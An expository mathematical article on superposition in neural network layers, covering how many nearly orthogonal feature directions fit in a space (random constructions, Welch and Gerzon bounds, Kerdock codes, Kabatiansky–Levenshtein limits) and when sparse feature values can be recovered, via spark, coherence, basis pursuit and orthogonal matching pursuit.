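# Packing nearly orthogonal feature directions, and when sparse recovery is guaranteed

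## Features as directions, and three questions about them

In superposition, one layer of a neural network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. Each property has its own direction in the layer's activation space. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles to one another, so they overlap a little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what trained networks do from their internal parts, study superposition because it would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Mathematicians studied the same arrangement earlier under other names. Their theory of sparse recovery gives conditions under which a short list of measurements determines a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

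### The additive model

When a network processes an input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, each layer produces a list of d numbers, the activation vector h. A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value, zero when the property is absent. "Written in French" might be a feature, or "mentions a dog". The additive model gives every feature i a fixed direction wᵢ in the d-dimensional space and takes the activation vector to be the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value xᵢ of its feature:

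h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx

Here x is the list of all n feature values, and W is the d-by-n matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear. Computing a feature's value from raw text, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, may take a very complicated function.

The model also assumes that n is larger than d and that x is sparse, meaning that only a few features are active (nonzero) on any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defends sparsity by noting that most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Work on networks usually also assumes that the values are nonnegative, since a property is either absent or present to some degree. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse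 signals from few measurements, normally allows both signs.

Some direct evidence supports additivity. In word embeddings, which are the vectors that language models assign to words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran a similar test on an image-recognition network. They added its activation vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the vector for a picture showing both. Over ten such cases, the match was clearly better than the baseline in the network's activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Ten cases is a small sample, and additivity does not hold everywhere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites trained language models in which some quantities vary along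 curved surfaces and some concepts occupy several dimensions at once. The additive model is therefore best treated as a working assumption about much of what a layer represents.

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that real networks pack extra features in this way. Klindt and colleagues credit Paul Smolensky with formally defining a forerunner, additive representation, in 1990. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea in artificial networks to Sanjeev Arora and co-authors, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of one vector per sense. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks and gave two mathematical reasons to expect it elsewhere: the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension, and a sparse vector can often be recovered after projection into a lower-dimensional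 space.

Superposition concerns feature directions, not individual neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each with its own neuron. If both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Having more directions than dimensions does not establish superposition either, since anyone can write down a matrix with more columns than rows. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore require that the directions overlap and that some decoder (a rule for computing feature values from h) can recover the features to within a stated tolerance. A layer uses superposition effectively when a decoder can recover more features from it than it has dimensions.

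### The same equation in older fields

The equation h = Wx is much older than its use for neural networks. In compressed sensing, h is a set of measurements, x is the sparse signal behind them, and W is known, often because an engineer chose it. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, uses the same equation, but W is unknown. The task is to find, from many examples of h, a set of directions that accounts for all of them with only a few active in each. Elhage and colleagues regard this as probably the most natural mathematical form of the interpretability problem, because researchers don't know a trained network's feature directions in advance.

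If the feature values are also statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, the model becomes linear independent component analysis (ICA), the standard method for problems such as separating overlapping voices in recordings. In ICA, the values x are called "sources" and W is called the "mixing matrix". The classical theory covers at most as many sources as observed dimensions, and the case n > d is called overcomplete ICA. The artificial data of Elhage and colleagues fit this case exactly in their basic setting, where each feature is independently zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

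Under the ICA reading, activations alone can determine the feature directions only up to order and scale, at best. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that h stays the same if we double a column of W and halve the matching source, or reorder the columns and the sources together. If several independent, equally scaled sources have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the data cannot identify their individual directions, because rotating these sources together leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Sparse features are zero most of the time, so they are far from Gaussian, which is one reason to hope that their directions can be found. ICA's identifiability theorems give the exact conditions.

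The assumption that features occur independently is an idealisation. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, and the overlap between their directions in the networks helped to reconstruct both words. Most of the theory treats overlap purely as noise, which is right for weakly correlated features but too pessimistic for features like these.

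### Overlap and interference

We can give every wᵢ length one by moving its original length into the feature's value. The inner product of two unit directions, ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, then measures their overlap. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The Gram matrix WᵀW is the n-by-n table of these inner products, with ones on its diagonal. The coherence μ is the largest absolute value among its off-diagonal entries, and it measures how close the most overlapping pair of directions comes to lying along the same line.

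The simplest way to read feature i from an activation vector is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. Substituting the additive model gives

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ

The first term is the value we want. The sum is interference, the false signal that other features add through their overlap with wᵢ. Only active features contribute to it. The set of all features active on an input is called the support, and its size is the sparsity k. An active feature therefore receives at most k − 1 interfering terms, however large n is.

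In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sparse combinations of learned directions. The layer has d = 768 dimensions, and the learned set of directions, or dictionary, has n = 4,096 members, of which k = 40 are active on each input. There are therefore 5.3 directions per dimension, and just under 1% of them are active at a time. The Gram matrix holds about 8.4 million distinct pairs, and there are roughly 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports of size 40. The researchers chose n and k as settings of the autoencoder, so these numbers don't measure how many features Pythia has. They are typical of dictionaries in use, though, and Nelson and colleagues used the same d, n and k for an image model and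 for artificial data with a known dictionary.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case of superposition, which shows most of what matters and needs only school algebra. Let d = 1 and n = 2, and let each feature independently be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Put the two directions opposite each other, W = [1, −1], so that the activation is the single number h = x₁ − x₂.

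One decoder uses the ReLU, the function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). A linear decoder may only multiply h by a constant and add another constant; for the first feature the choice with the smallest average squared error is p + h/2. The four possible inputs come out like this:

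| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU decoder's (x₁, x₂) | Best linear estimate of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | p |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | p + ½ |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | p − ½ |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | p |

The ReLU decoder errs only in the last row. Its average squared error on each feature is therefore p², against a variance of p(1 − p), and the share of variance it explains is

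R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The linear decoder does far worse. The covariance of x₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation between them is exactly ½, however rare the features are. The table shows why. A straight line that rises by a half when the first feature is active alone must also fall by a half when the second is active alone, whereas the ReLU outputs zero in the second case.

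Sharing the dimension is also worthwhile in this example if the features are sparse enough. Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the second gives an average squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below ½. A fairer comparison guesses the second feature's average value, which reduces the error to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below ⅓. Small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues learn the opposite-directions arrangement when features are sparse.

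A linear probe, which is a linear decoder trained on labelled examples, can be used to test whether a network represents a feature. Even if the probe's score is mediocre, a nonlinear decoder might be able to read the feature almost perfectly.

No decoder can correct the last row of the table, because "both" and "neither" produce the same activation, h = 0. Whether that counts as failure depends on the guarantee one wants. Recovery is exact for inputs with at most one active feature, but exact recovery of every input with up to two is impossible. On average over random inputs, recovery is excellent when p is small.

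### Packing, recovery and identification

Any such arrangement raises three separate questions. The first, packing, is how many directions fit into d dimensions if no two may overlap by more than a given amount. The second, recovery, is whether one can compute the feature values x from an activation vector h when W is known, which is the problem of compressed sensing. The third, identification, is whether one can find an unknown W from a large collection of activation vectors, which is the problem of dictionary learning and ICA. The existence of a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions implies that a network can use that many features, or that researchers can find them, only under further conditions. People sometimes overlook this and treat an answer to one question as an answer to the next.

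Packing constrains only pairs of directions, but recovery depends on sums of many. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. With 40 features active at value 1, each receives 39 interfering terms. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the terms mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.23. If the signs agree, the terms add up to 1.4, which is larger than the signal itself. A more sophisticated decoder may still recover the features, but good spacing alone does not guarantee that any decoder will. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, which are as widely spread as three directions in a plane can be. They sum to zero, so three equally active features produce the same activation vector as no active features.

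Without sparsity, the feature values cannot be recovered from an activation vector. If the 4,096 directions of the running example span the whole space, each activation vector is consistent with a 3,328-dimensional family of feature values. Sparse recovery works if only one member of that family has 40 or fewer nonzero entries and a practical procedure can find it. Any claim of recovery therefore has to specify the inputs covered, the error permitted and the decoders allowed.

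Recovering feature values with a known W also does not show that W itself can be found. In the one-dimensional example, suppose an observer sees only the activations, a long list of 1s, 0s and −1s. The list could come from two nonnegative features with opposite directions, or from a single feature with direction 1 that takes the values 1, 0 and −1. Both descriptions reproduce every activation exactly, and only the assumption that values are nonnegative rules out the second. For the same reason, accurate reconstruction by a learned dictionary is weak evidence that its directions are the ones the network uses.

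Identifying W does not guarantee that x can be recovered either. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that when sources outnumber observations, W has no left inverse to turn h back into x, although the data may still determine W. This is because every sample carries information about the same W, while each x must be recovered from its own h. Sparsity can make x recoverable without a left inverse, but not for every dictionary. Nelson and colleagues proved that there are dictionaries of unit directions for which, given any continuous sparse encoder, another encoder reconstructs the data equally well but selects a different set of active features on a nonnegligible share of inputs. Two research teams could therefore agree on every direction in such a dictionary and still disagree about which features were present in a given sentence.

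## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

A d-dimensional space fits at most d mutually perpendicular directions. It fits more if small overlaps are acceptable, and how many more depends on the dimension and the size of the overlap. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them lies between −ε and ε. For unit vectors this cosine is the inner product, so all pairs in a set are ε-almost orthogonal exactly when the coherence μ of the set is at most ε. Setting ε to 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees.

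Nobody knows the largest number of nearly orthogonal directions for d = 768 and ε = 0.1. The question is a version of the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions. Known results give lower and upper bounds on the number, and the gap between them is usually very wide.

### Choosing directions at random

The standard existence proof uses random vectors. This version follows Longest path search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, a post on a mathematics blog. Each vector has d coordinates, and each coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so the vector has length one. Because the product of two independent random signs is also a random sign, the inner product of two such vectors is (Z₁ + … + Z_d)/d, where the Z's are independent random signs. It exceeds ε when the sum exceeds dε.

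To bound the probability of this, take any λ > 0 and apply Markov's inequality (a nonnegative random quantity with mean m exceeds a with probability at most m/a) to the exponential of λ times the sum:

Pr(Z₁ + … + Z_d > dε) ≤ ((e^λ + e^−λ)/2)^d · e^(−λdε) ≤ exp(d(λ²/2 − λε))

The last step uses the fact that (e^λ + e^−λ)/2 is at most exp(λ²/2). The best choice is λ = ε, which gives exp(−dε²/2). An inner product below −ε is equally unlikely, so for two random directions u and v

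Pr(|⟨u, v⟩| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2)

A set of n directions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, n(n − 1)·exp(−dε²/2), which is below 1 if n is at most exp(dε²/4). A random set of that size then has a nonzero chance of containing no failing pairs, so at least one set with no failing pairs exists.

The number of directions grows exponentially with d, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is only d/400. In a more careful argument, we pick the directions one at a time. Each direction already chosen rules out at most a fraction 2·exp(−dε²/2) of all sign vectors, so we can continue until we have at least ½·exp(dε²/2) directions. The table gives both guarantees for the widths of the smallest GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and GPT-3, which Luisto lists.

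| Dimensions d | All at once, exp(dε²/4), at ε = 0.1 | One at a time, ½·exp(dε²/2), at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 7 | 23 |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 12,288 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

In 768 dimensions both guarantees are useless, because the coordinate axes already give 768 exactly orthogonal directions. The first guarantee exceeds the number of axes only above roughly 3,200 dimensions. Doubling the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the exponent in the first guarantee and raises its value for d = 768 from 7 to about 2,200 directions.

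Writers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions exist. Given any N points in a space of any dimension, the lemma says that some linear map into d dimensions multiplies every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η, as long as d is larger than 8·ln(N)/η². If the points are N perpendicular unit vectors and the origin, their images overlap by at most 2η/(1 − η), so the lemma does imply the exponential count, but its bound is much weaker than the direct argument's. Luisto calculated that in 768 dimensions the lemma guarantees only 13 directions, even with overlaps of roughly a third. The direct argument guarantees 1.8 billion at ε = ⅓. Both exponents are proportional to dε², but the lemma's is about an eighth as large, mostly because η must be less than half of ε to keep the overlaps within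 ε.

### Total overlap and the Welch bound

How small can the overlaps be if n and d are fixed? A short proof that Shi and colleagues give starts from the Gram matrix WᵀW. It has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. They add up to n, because each of the n diagonal entries is 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d numbers with sum n have squares that add up to at least n²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the total-overlap inequality:

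Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d

The left side has n(n − 1) terms, and the largest of them is at least as big as their average. Dividing and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

For the running example, with n = 4,096 and d = 768, this is 0.0325, so no arrangement of 4,096 directions can have a smaller coherence.

Random directions do much worse on this measure. A pair typically overlaps by 0.036, but the largest of the 8.4 million overlaps among 4,096 random directions is about 5.3 times that. Their coherence is therefore about 0.19, six times the Welch bound. Their total overlap is close to the minimum, with an expected sum of squared overlaps of n(n − 1)/d = 21,840, which is 23% above the lowest possible value of 17,749.

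The Welch bound is weak when directions far outnumber dimensions, because it rises towards 1/√d as n grows but never exceeds it. For d = 768, it stays below 0.0361 whether n is ten thousand or ten billion. Stronger bounds for such large n require other arguments.

### Tight and equiangular frames

The total-overlap inequality becomes an equality when the d eigenvalues all equal n/d, which is the same as WWᵀ = (n/d)·I. A set of directions with WWᵀ proportional to the identity is a tight frame. It covers the space evenly, in the sense that the sum of a vector's squared inner products with all the directions depends only on the vector's length. The individual overlaps may still differ. For example, five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame in the plane, with overlaps of size 0.31 between neighbours and 0.81 between the other pairs.

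A set of unit vectors attains the Welch bound only if its overlaps also all have the same size. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) defines an equiangular tight frame (ETF) as a tight frame of unit vectors with the same |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| for every pair, and notes that ETFs are exactly the sets that attain the bound. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane form an ETF with coherence ½. In three dimensions, six unit vectors along the lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron form an ETF with coherence 1/√5.

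ETFs cannot be arbitrarily large, because d dimensions contain at most d(d + 1)/2 equiangular lines, which is Gerzon's limit. The proof replaces each direction w with the symmetric d-by-d matrix wwᵀ. The inner product of two such matrices is the square of the original overlap, so for equiangular lines it is 1 for a matrix with itself and μ² for every other pair. Matrices with these inner products are linearly independent if μ is below 1, so there can be at most d(d + 1)/2 of them, the dimension of the space of symmetric d-by-d matrices. In the plane the limit is three lines, so five directions cannot reach their Welch bound of 0.61. The best possible coherence for five is 0.81, which the pentagon achieves.

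The only known nontrivial real examples at Gerzon's limit are in 2, 3, 7 and 23 dimensions, with 3, 6, 28 and 276 lines. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (2018), by Boris Bukh and Christopher Cox, uses such systems in a different packing problem, which is how close to orthogonal d + k directions in d dimensions can be when k is fixed and d is large. It settles the question for k = 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23, using systems of k(k + 1)/2 equiangular lines in k dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a simple correspondence between ETFs in different dimensions. Every ETF of n directions in d dimensions has a partner of n directions in n − d dimensions, called its Naimark complement, with the signs of all overlaps reversed. A few extra directions add little coherence when d is large, because splitting the space into k perpendicular blocks of equal dimension and fitting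 one extra direction into each gives a coherence of only k/d.

No ETF of 4,096 directions exists for d = 768, even though 4,096 is well below Gerzon's limit of 295,296. If one existed, subtracting the identity from its Gram matrix and dividing by μ would give a matrix S whose entries are all 0, 1 or −1. The Gram matrix would have rank 768, so it would have the eigenvalue zero 3,328 times, and S would have the eigenvalue −1/μ equally often. Here 1/μ is √945, which is irrational. Because the entries of S are whole numbers, −√945 and +√945 must occur as eigenvalues equally often. That would require 6,656 eigenvalues, but S has only 4,096. The best coherence for the running example is therefore strictly above 0.0325, by an unknown amount.

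### What people can build in 768 dimensions

Luisto searched for good sets by computer. One method drew random unit vectors, and another took a random orthonormal basis in a higher dimension and kept only the first d coordinates of each vector. Both methods generated twice as many vectors as needed and discarded half. A third method started from random vectors and moved them step by step to reduce an energy that is high when a vector lies close to another vector or to its opposite. The table compares the best results in 768 dimensions with the Welch bound and the approximate coherence of random directions.

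| Directions n | Welch bound | Best found by Luisto | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.18 |
| 3,000 | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.20 |

So more than ten times as many directions as dimensions fit at a tolerance of 0.1, where the random argument guarantees 7. Algebraic constructions show that these results are still some way from the limit, although Luisto suggests that agreement between different search methods could be weak evidence that a real limit is near. For example, the coordinate axes and the columns of a scaled Hadamard matrix (an orthogonal 768-by-768 matrix whose entries are all ±1/√768) together make 1,536 directions with coherence 0.036, while Luisto's best set of 1,500 has coherence 0.041.

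Kerdock codes, a classical family of binary codes, give many more directions. In any dimension m that is a power of four, they produce m/2 + 1 orthonormal bases, and any two directions from different bases overlap by exactly 1/√m. For m = 256 that is 129 bases, or 33,024 directions, with coherence 1/16. A 768-dimensional space can be divided into three perpendicular blocks of 256 dimensions, and putting a copy in each gives 99,072 directions with coherence 0.0625, which is lower than Luisto's figure for 5,000 directions.

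Any 4,096 of these directions can be used in the running example. The lowest possible coherence for the example is therefore between 0.0325 and 0.0625, compared with 0.19 for random directions. This doesn't imply that training would find directions with coherence this low.

### Upper limits when directions far outnumber dimensions

Comparing areas on the sphere gives a simple upper limit. If two directions are nearly orthogonal, caps centered on them with an angular radius of half the angle between them don't overlap, so the sphere's area limits how many caps fit. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, Luisto's calculation gives a limit of about 10¹³⁴. At ε = 0, the same method gives about 10¹¹⁷, though the true maximum is 768.

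The number of unit vectors that fit in d dimensions depends heavily on the sign of the overlap allowed between them. If every pair of n unit vectors has an inner product of at most −ε, the squared length of their sum is at most n − n(n − 1)ε. A squared length cannot be negative, so n is at most 1 + 1/ε, whatever the dimension. If the inner products only have to be zero or negative, the limit is 2d, as Rankin proved, and the coordinate axes and their opposites reach it. If small positive inner products are also allowed, the number can be exponential in d. Coherence is stricter than any of these conditions in one respect, because it counts a direction and its opposite as overlapping completely.

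To get a good limit on coherence for large n, one can apply the total-overlap inequality in a bigger space. Replace each direction w by the list of all products of t of its coordinates. The inner product of two such lists is the t-th power of the original inner product, so an overlap of ε shrinks to ε^t. Because the order of the factors doesn't matter, the lists lie in a space of dimension D = (d + t − 1)!/(t!(d − 1)!), which is much larger than d but finite. The inequality then gives

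n ≤ D/(1 − Dε^(2t)), provided that Dε^(2t) < 1

Gerzon's argument uses the same device with t = 2. Noga Alon used higher powers to prove a more general theorem about matrices close to the identity. *Some upper and lower bounds on PSD-rank* (2014) states it for an n-by-n matrix whose diagonal entries have absolute value at least ½ and whose other entries have absolute value at most ε, where ε lies between 1/(2√n) and ¼. The rank of such a matrix is at least c·log n/(ε²·log(1/ε)) for some constant c. A Gram matrix of n directions has rank at most d, so the theorem limits the number of directions to 2^(C·d·ε²·log(1/ε)), where C is another constant. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) gives the theorem in this form.

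This upper limit nearly matches the random construction, since both exponents are dε² up to constants and a factor of log(1/ε). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) points out that Alon's theorem also shows that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is close to the best possible, because a map into far fewer dimensions would produce more nearly orthogonal directions than the theorem permits.

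Together these results show how the number of directions depends on the way ε varies with d. If ε = c/√d with c below 1, taking t = 1 gives n < d/(1 − c²), so the number of directions is at most a fixed multiple of d. With c = ½, there can be at most a third more directions than dimensions. At ε = 1/√d this bound no longer applies, but t = 2 gives a bound of about d², which the Kerdock directions match up to a factor of about two. If ε is a constant times √(ln d/d), the random argument gives a power of d, which is higher for a larger constant. The number is exponential in d only when ε stays fixed as d grows. The statement that a layer has room for exponentially many features therefore assumes a tolerance that does not shrink as the layer gets wider.

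### The upper limits in late 2026

For fixed ε, the strongest general limits come from coding theory. A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere whose pairwise inner products are at most some α. Because α is only an upper limit, adding the opposites of n directions with coherence ε gives a code of 2n points. In 1978 Kabatiansky and Levenshtein used linear programming to bound the size of such codes. According to *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025), later work had improved their bound only by constant factors, and for spherical codes only at angles below about 63 degrees.

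In August 2026 an OpenAI model improved the exponent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced exponentially better bounds for binary codes and similar results for spherical codes. The model also wrote a version of the proofs that a computer can check. For inner products of at most ½, the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound allows about 2^(0.4009d) points and the new bound allows about 2^(0.3966d), according to *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Laarhoven, 2026).

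The idea behind the improvement is close to the Welch bound. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (Barg, 2026) explains it for binary codes, where the previous best bound dated from a 1977 paper by McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch. A proof of the old bound assigns each codeword a line in a much larger space, of dimension D, so that the lines of different codewords are nearly perpendicular. An inequality like the total-overlap one then limits the number of codewords to roughly D. The new proof assigns each codeword a subspace of dimension s instead of a line. Only about D/s of these subspaces fit, and s can be exponentially large. Alrabiah and Guruswami reached the same bound for binary codes at the same time, using quantum information theory.

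The improvement is tiny for nearly orthogonal vectors. A binary code corresponds to a set of sign vectors like those in the random argument, and two codewords that differ in 45% of their positions have inner product 0.1. At that distance, Barg gives the upper bound's exponent as 0.02527d before the improvement and 0.02526d after it, which lowers the limit on the number of vectors by only about 7% even for d = 12,288. The best general lower bound at the same distance, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, has exponent 0.0072d, so the true exponent for sign vectors is known only to within a factor of 3.5.

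These exponents describe what happens as d tends to infinity, and they are unreliable at the widths of real layers. For d = 1,024 and an overlap of 1/32, the 1977 exponent alone would suggest a limit of about ten directions, but the Kerdock construction gives 525,312.

### Overlap in pairs and in sums

When 40 features are active at value 1, random directions give a typical interference of 0.23. A hypothetical set that met the Welch bound exactly would lower this only to about √39 × 0.0325, or 0.20, if the signs of the overlaps varied at random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that in an ETF with n greater than d + 1, at most one direction has mostly positive or mostly negative inner products with the others, so the signs are fairly balanced. A sixfold reduction in coherence would thus remove only about a tenth of the typical interference, which depends on the average squared overlap. Random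 directions already keep that average low.

Coherence matters much more for the least favourable combination of features. With random directions, the 39 features that overlap most positively with a given one have an average overlap of about 0.097, for a total of 3.8. In the imaginary set, the total could not exceed 39 × 0.0325, or 1.3, which is about a third as much but still larger than the signal.

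Garg and colleagues control every sum by requiring each pair of directions to overlap by less than ε/k, so that k active features with values of at most 1 cannot cause a total interference above ε. The exponent in the random argument is proportional to the square of the permitted overlap, so dividing the overlap by k divides the exponent by k².

For an application in cryptography, Laarhoven studied sets of unit vectors in which every sum of between two and m distinct members, each with a plus or minus sign, is longer than 1. If this condition holds for m = 80, any two different groups of 40 features, all with value 1, produce activation vectors more than 1 apart. Laarhoven's bounds show that the largest such sets still grow exponentially with d, as 2^(cd) with c between 0.031 and 0.076. As m increases, c falls roughly in proportion to (log m)/m, much more slowly than 1/m². The condition keeps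 the activation vectors of different groups apart, but it does not ensure that inner products with the feature directions identify the active group.

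## Coherence as a guarantee, and its square-root limit

Low coherence guarantees recovery when few enough features are active. The classical proof uses a property of W called its spark, which determines when two different sets of feature values can produce the same activation vector.

### When a sparse code is unique

A code for h is any list of feature values x with Wx = h. If x and y are different codes for h, then W(x − y) = 0, so the columns of W on which x and y differ are linearly dependent, meaning some combination of them with coefficients not all zero adds to zero. The spark of W is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent.

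Suppose that the spark is larger than 2k, and that x and y each have at most k nonzero entries and give the same activation vector. Then W sends x − y to zero. Any nonzero vector that W sends to zero has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark, but x − y has at most 2k, so x = y. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, notes that the condition is also necessary. If 2k or fewer columns are dependent, some nontrivial combination of them equals zero. We can split its terms across the equation, with at most k on each side, to get two different k-sparse codes for the same activation vector.

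The spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (2009) that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. So for 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, and every code with up to 384 active features is unique.

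The theorem allows feature values of either sign. The opposite directions W = [1, −1] have spark 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness even for one active feature. Setting the first feature to 1 or the second to −1 gives the same h = 1. Requiring nonnegative values rules out the second option. For nonnegative features, a large spark is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

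The spark is also very hard to compute. Confirming by brute force that a particular dictionary of 4,096 directions has a spark above 80 would require checking about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general and assumes a spark above 2k in its theorem about sparse autoencoders. Coherence is much easier to compute, since it requires only 8.4 million inner products for the same dictionary.

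### From coherence to spark

Suppose that p unit directions are dependent, so that c₁w₁ + … + c_p w_p = 0 with at least one nonzero coefficient. Number them so that c₁ has the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of the equation with w₁ gives

|c₁| = |Σⱼ≥₂ cⱼ⟨w₁, wⱼ⟩| ≤ (p − 1)·μ·|c₁|

Dividing by |c₁| gives p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. No smaller set can be dependent, so

spark(W) ≥ 1 + 1/μ

Bruckstein and colleagues prove this from the Gram matrix. The inner products of any p directions form a p-by-p block of that matrix, with ones on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most μ elsewhere. If (p − 1)μ is below 1, each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The block is then strictly diagonally dominant and therefore invertible, so the p directions are linearly independent.

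Combining this bound with the uniqueness theorem gives the classical coherence condition. Every k-sparse code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, or equivalently μ(2k − 1) < 1

The factor of 2 is needed because uniqueness compares two codes, which together can use up to 2k directions. Wang and colleagues give the condition as μ(k − 1) < 1, which ensures only that any k directions are independent. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have μ = ½, so they satisfy this condition for k = 2. But w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so a code with two active features and a code with one produce the same activation vector.

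David Donoho and Xiaoming Huo proved the result for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases. In 2003, Rémi Gribonval and Morten Nielsen extended it to every dictionary, and Donoho and Michael Elad derived it from the spark, a term they introduced (Tropp 2010, *The Sparsity Gap*).

### Two algorithms that find the code

A unique code still has to be found, and trying all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports of size 40 is impossible. Under the coherence condition, two practical algorithms are guaranteed to find it.

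Basis pursuit finds the code for h with the smallest sum of absolute values, |x₁| + … + |xₙ|. Minimising the number of nonzero entries leads to a combinatorial search, but the sum of absolute values is convex, and standard linear-programming software can minimise it.

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one feature at a time. It starts with the residual r = h and an empty list of features. At each step it adds the feature whose direction has the largest absolute inner product with r, fits h by least squares using all the directions on the list, and sets r to the part of h that the fit leaves unexplained. It stops when r is zero. For the running example, 40 steps take about 126 million multiplications to compute the inner products, plus the small least-squares fits.

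The same coherence condition guarantees that this greedy method works. If k features are active and the largest value has size a, the inner product of h with that feature's direction is at least a − (k − 1)μa in size, because each of the other active features can subtract at most μa. The inner product with any inactive direction is at most kμa in size. The first choice is therefore an active feature if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the coherence condition. After the fit, the residual is still a combination of the same k directions, so the argument applies to every later step. The residual is also perpendicular to every direction already chosen, so the algorithm never picks a feature twice. After k steps it has found the whole support, and the fit gives the exact values.

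For basis pursuit, let x be the true code, let y be any other code for h, and write e = y − x and E = |e₁| + … + |eₙ|. Since We = 0, taking inner products as before gives |eᵢ| ≤ μ(E − |eᵢ|), so no entry of e exceeds Eμ/(1 + μ) in absolute value. The absolute values of the entries on the k active features therefore add up to at most kEμ/(1 + μ), which is less than E/2 under the coherence condition. Moving from x to y can reduce the sum of absolute values by less than E/2 on the active features, but increases it by more than E/2 on the inactive features, where x is zero, so the true code has the smallest sum.

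Donoho and Elad, and Gribonval and Nielsen, proved the result for basis pursuit, and Tropp extended it to orthogonal matching pursuit. Although the same condition applies to both methods, Tropp cites experiments in which basis pursuit was more powerful. Orthogonal matching pursuit has simpler and faster implementations.

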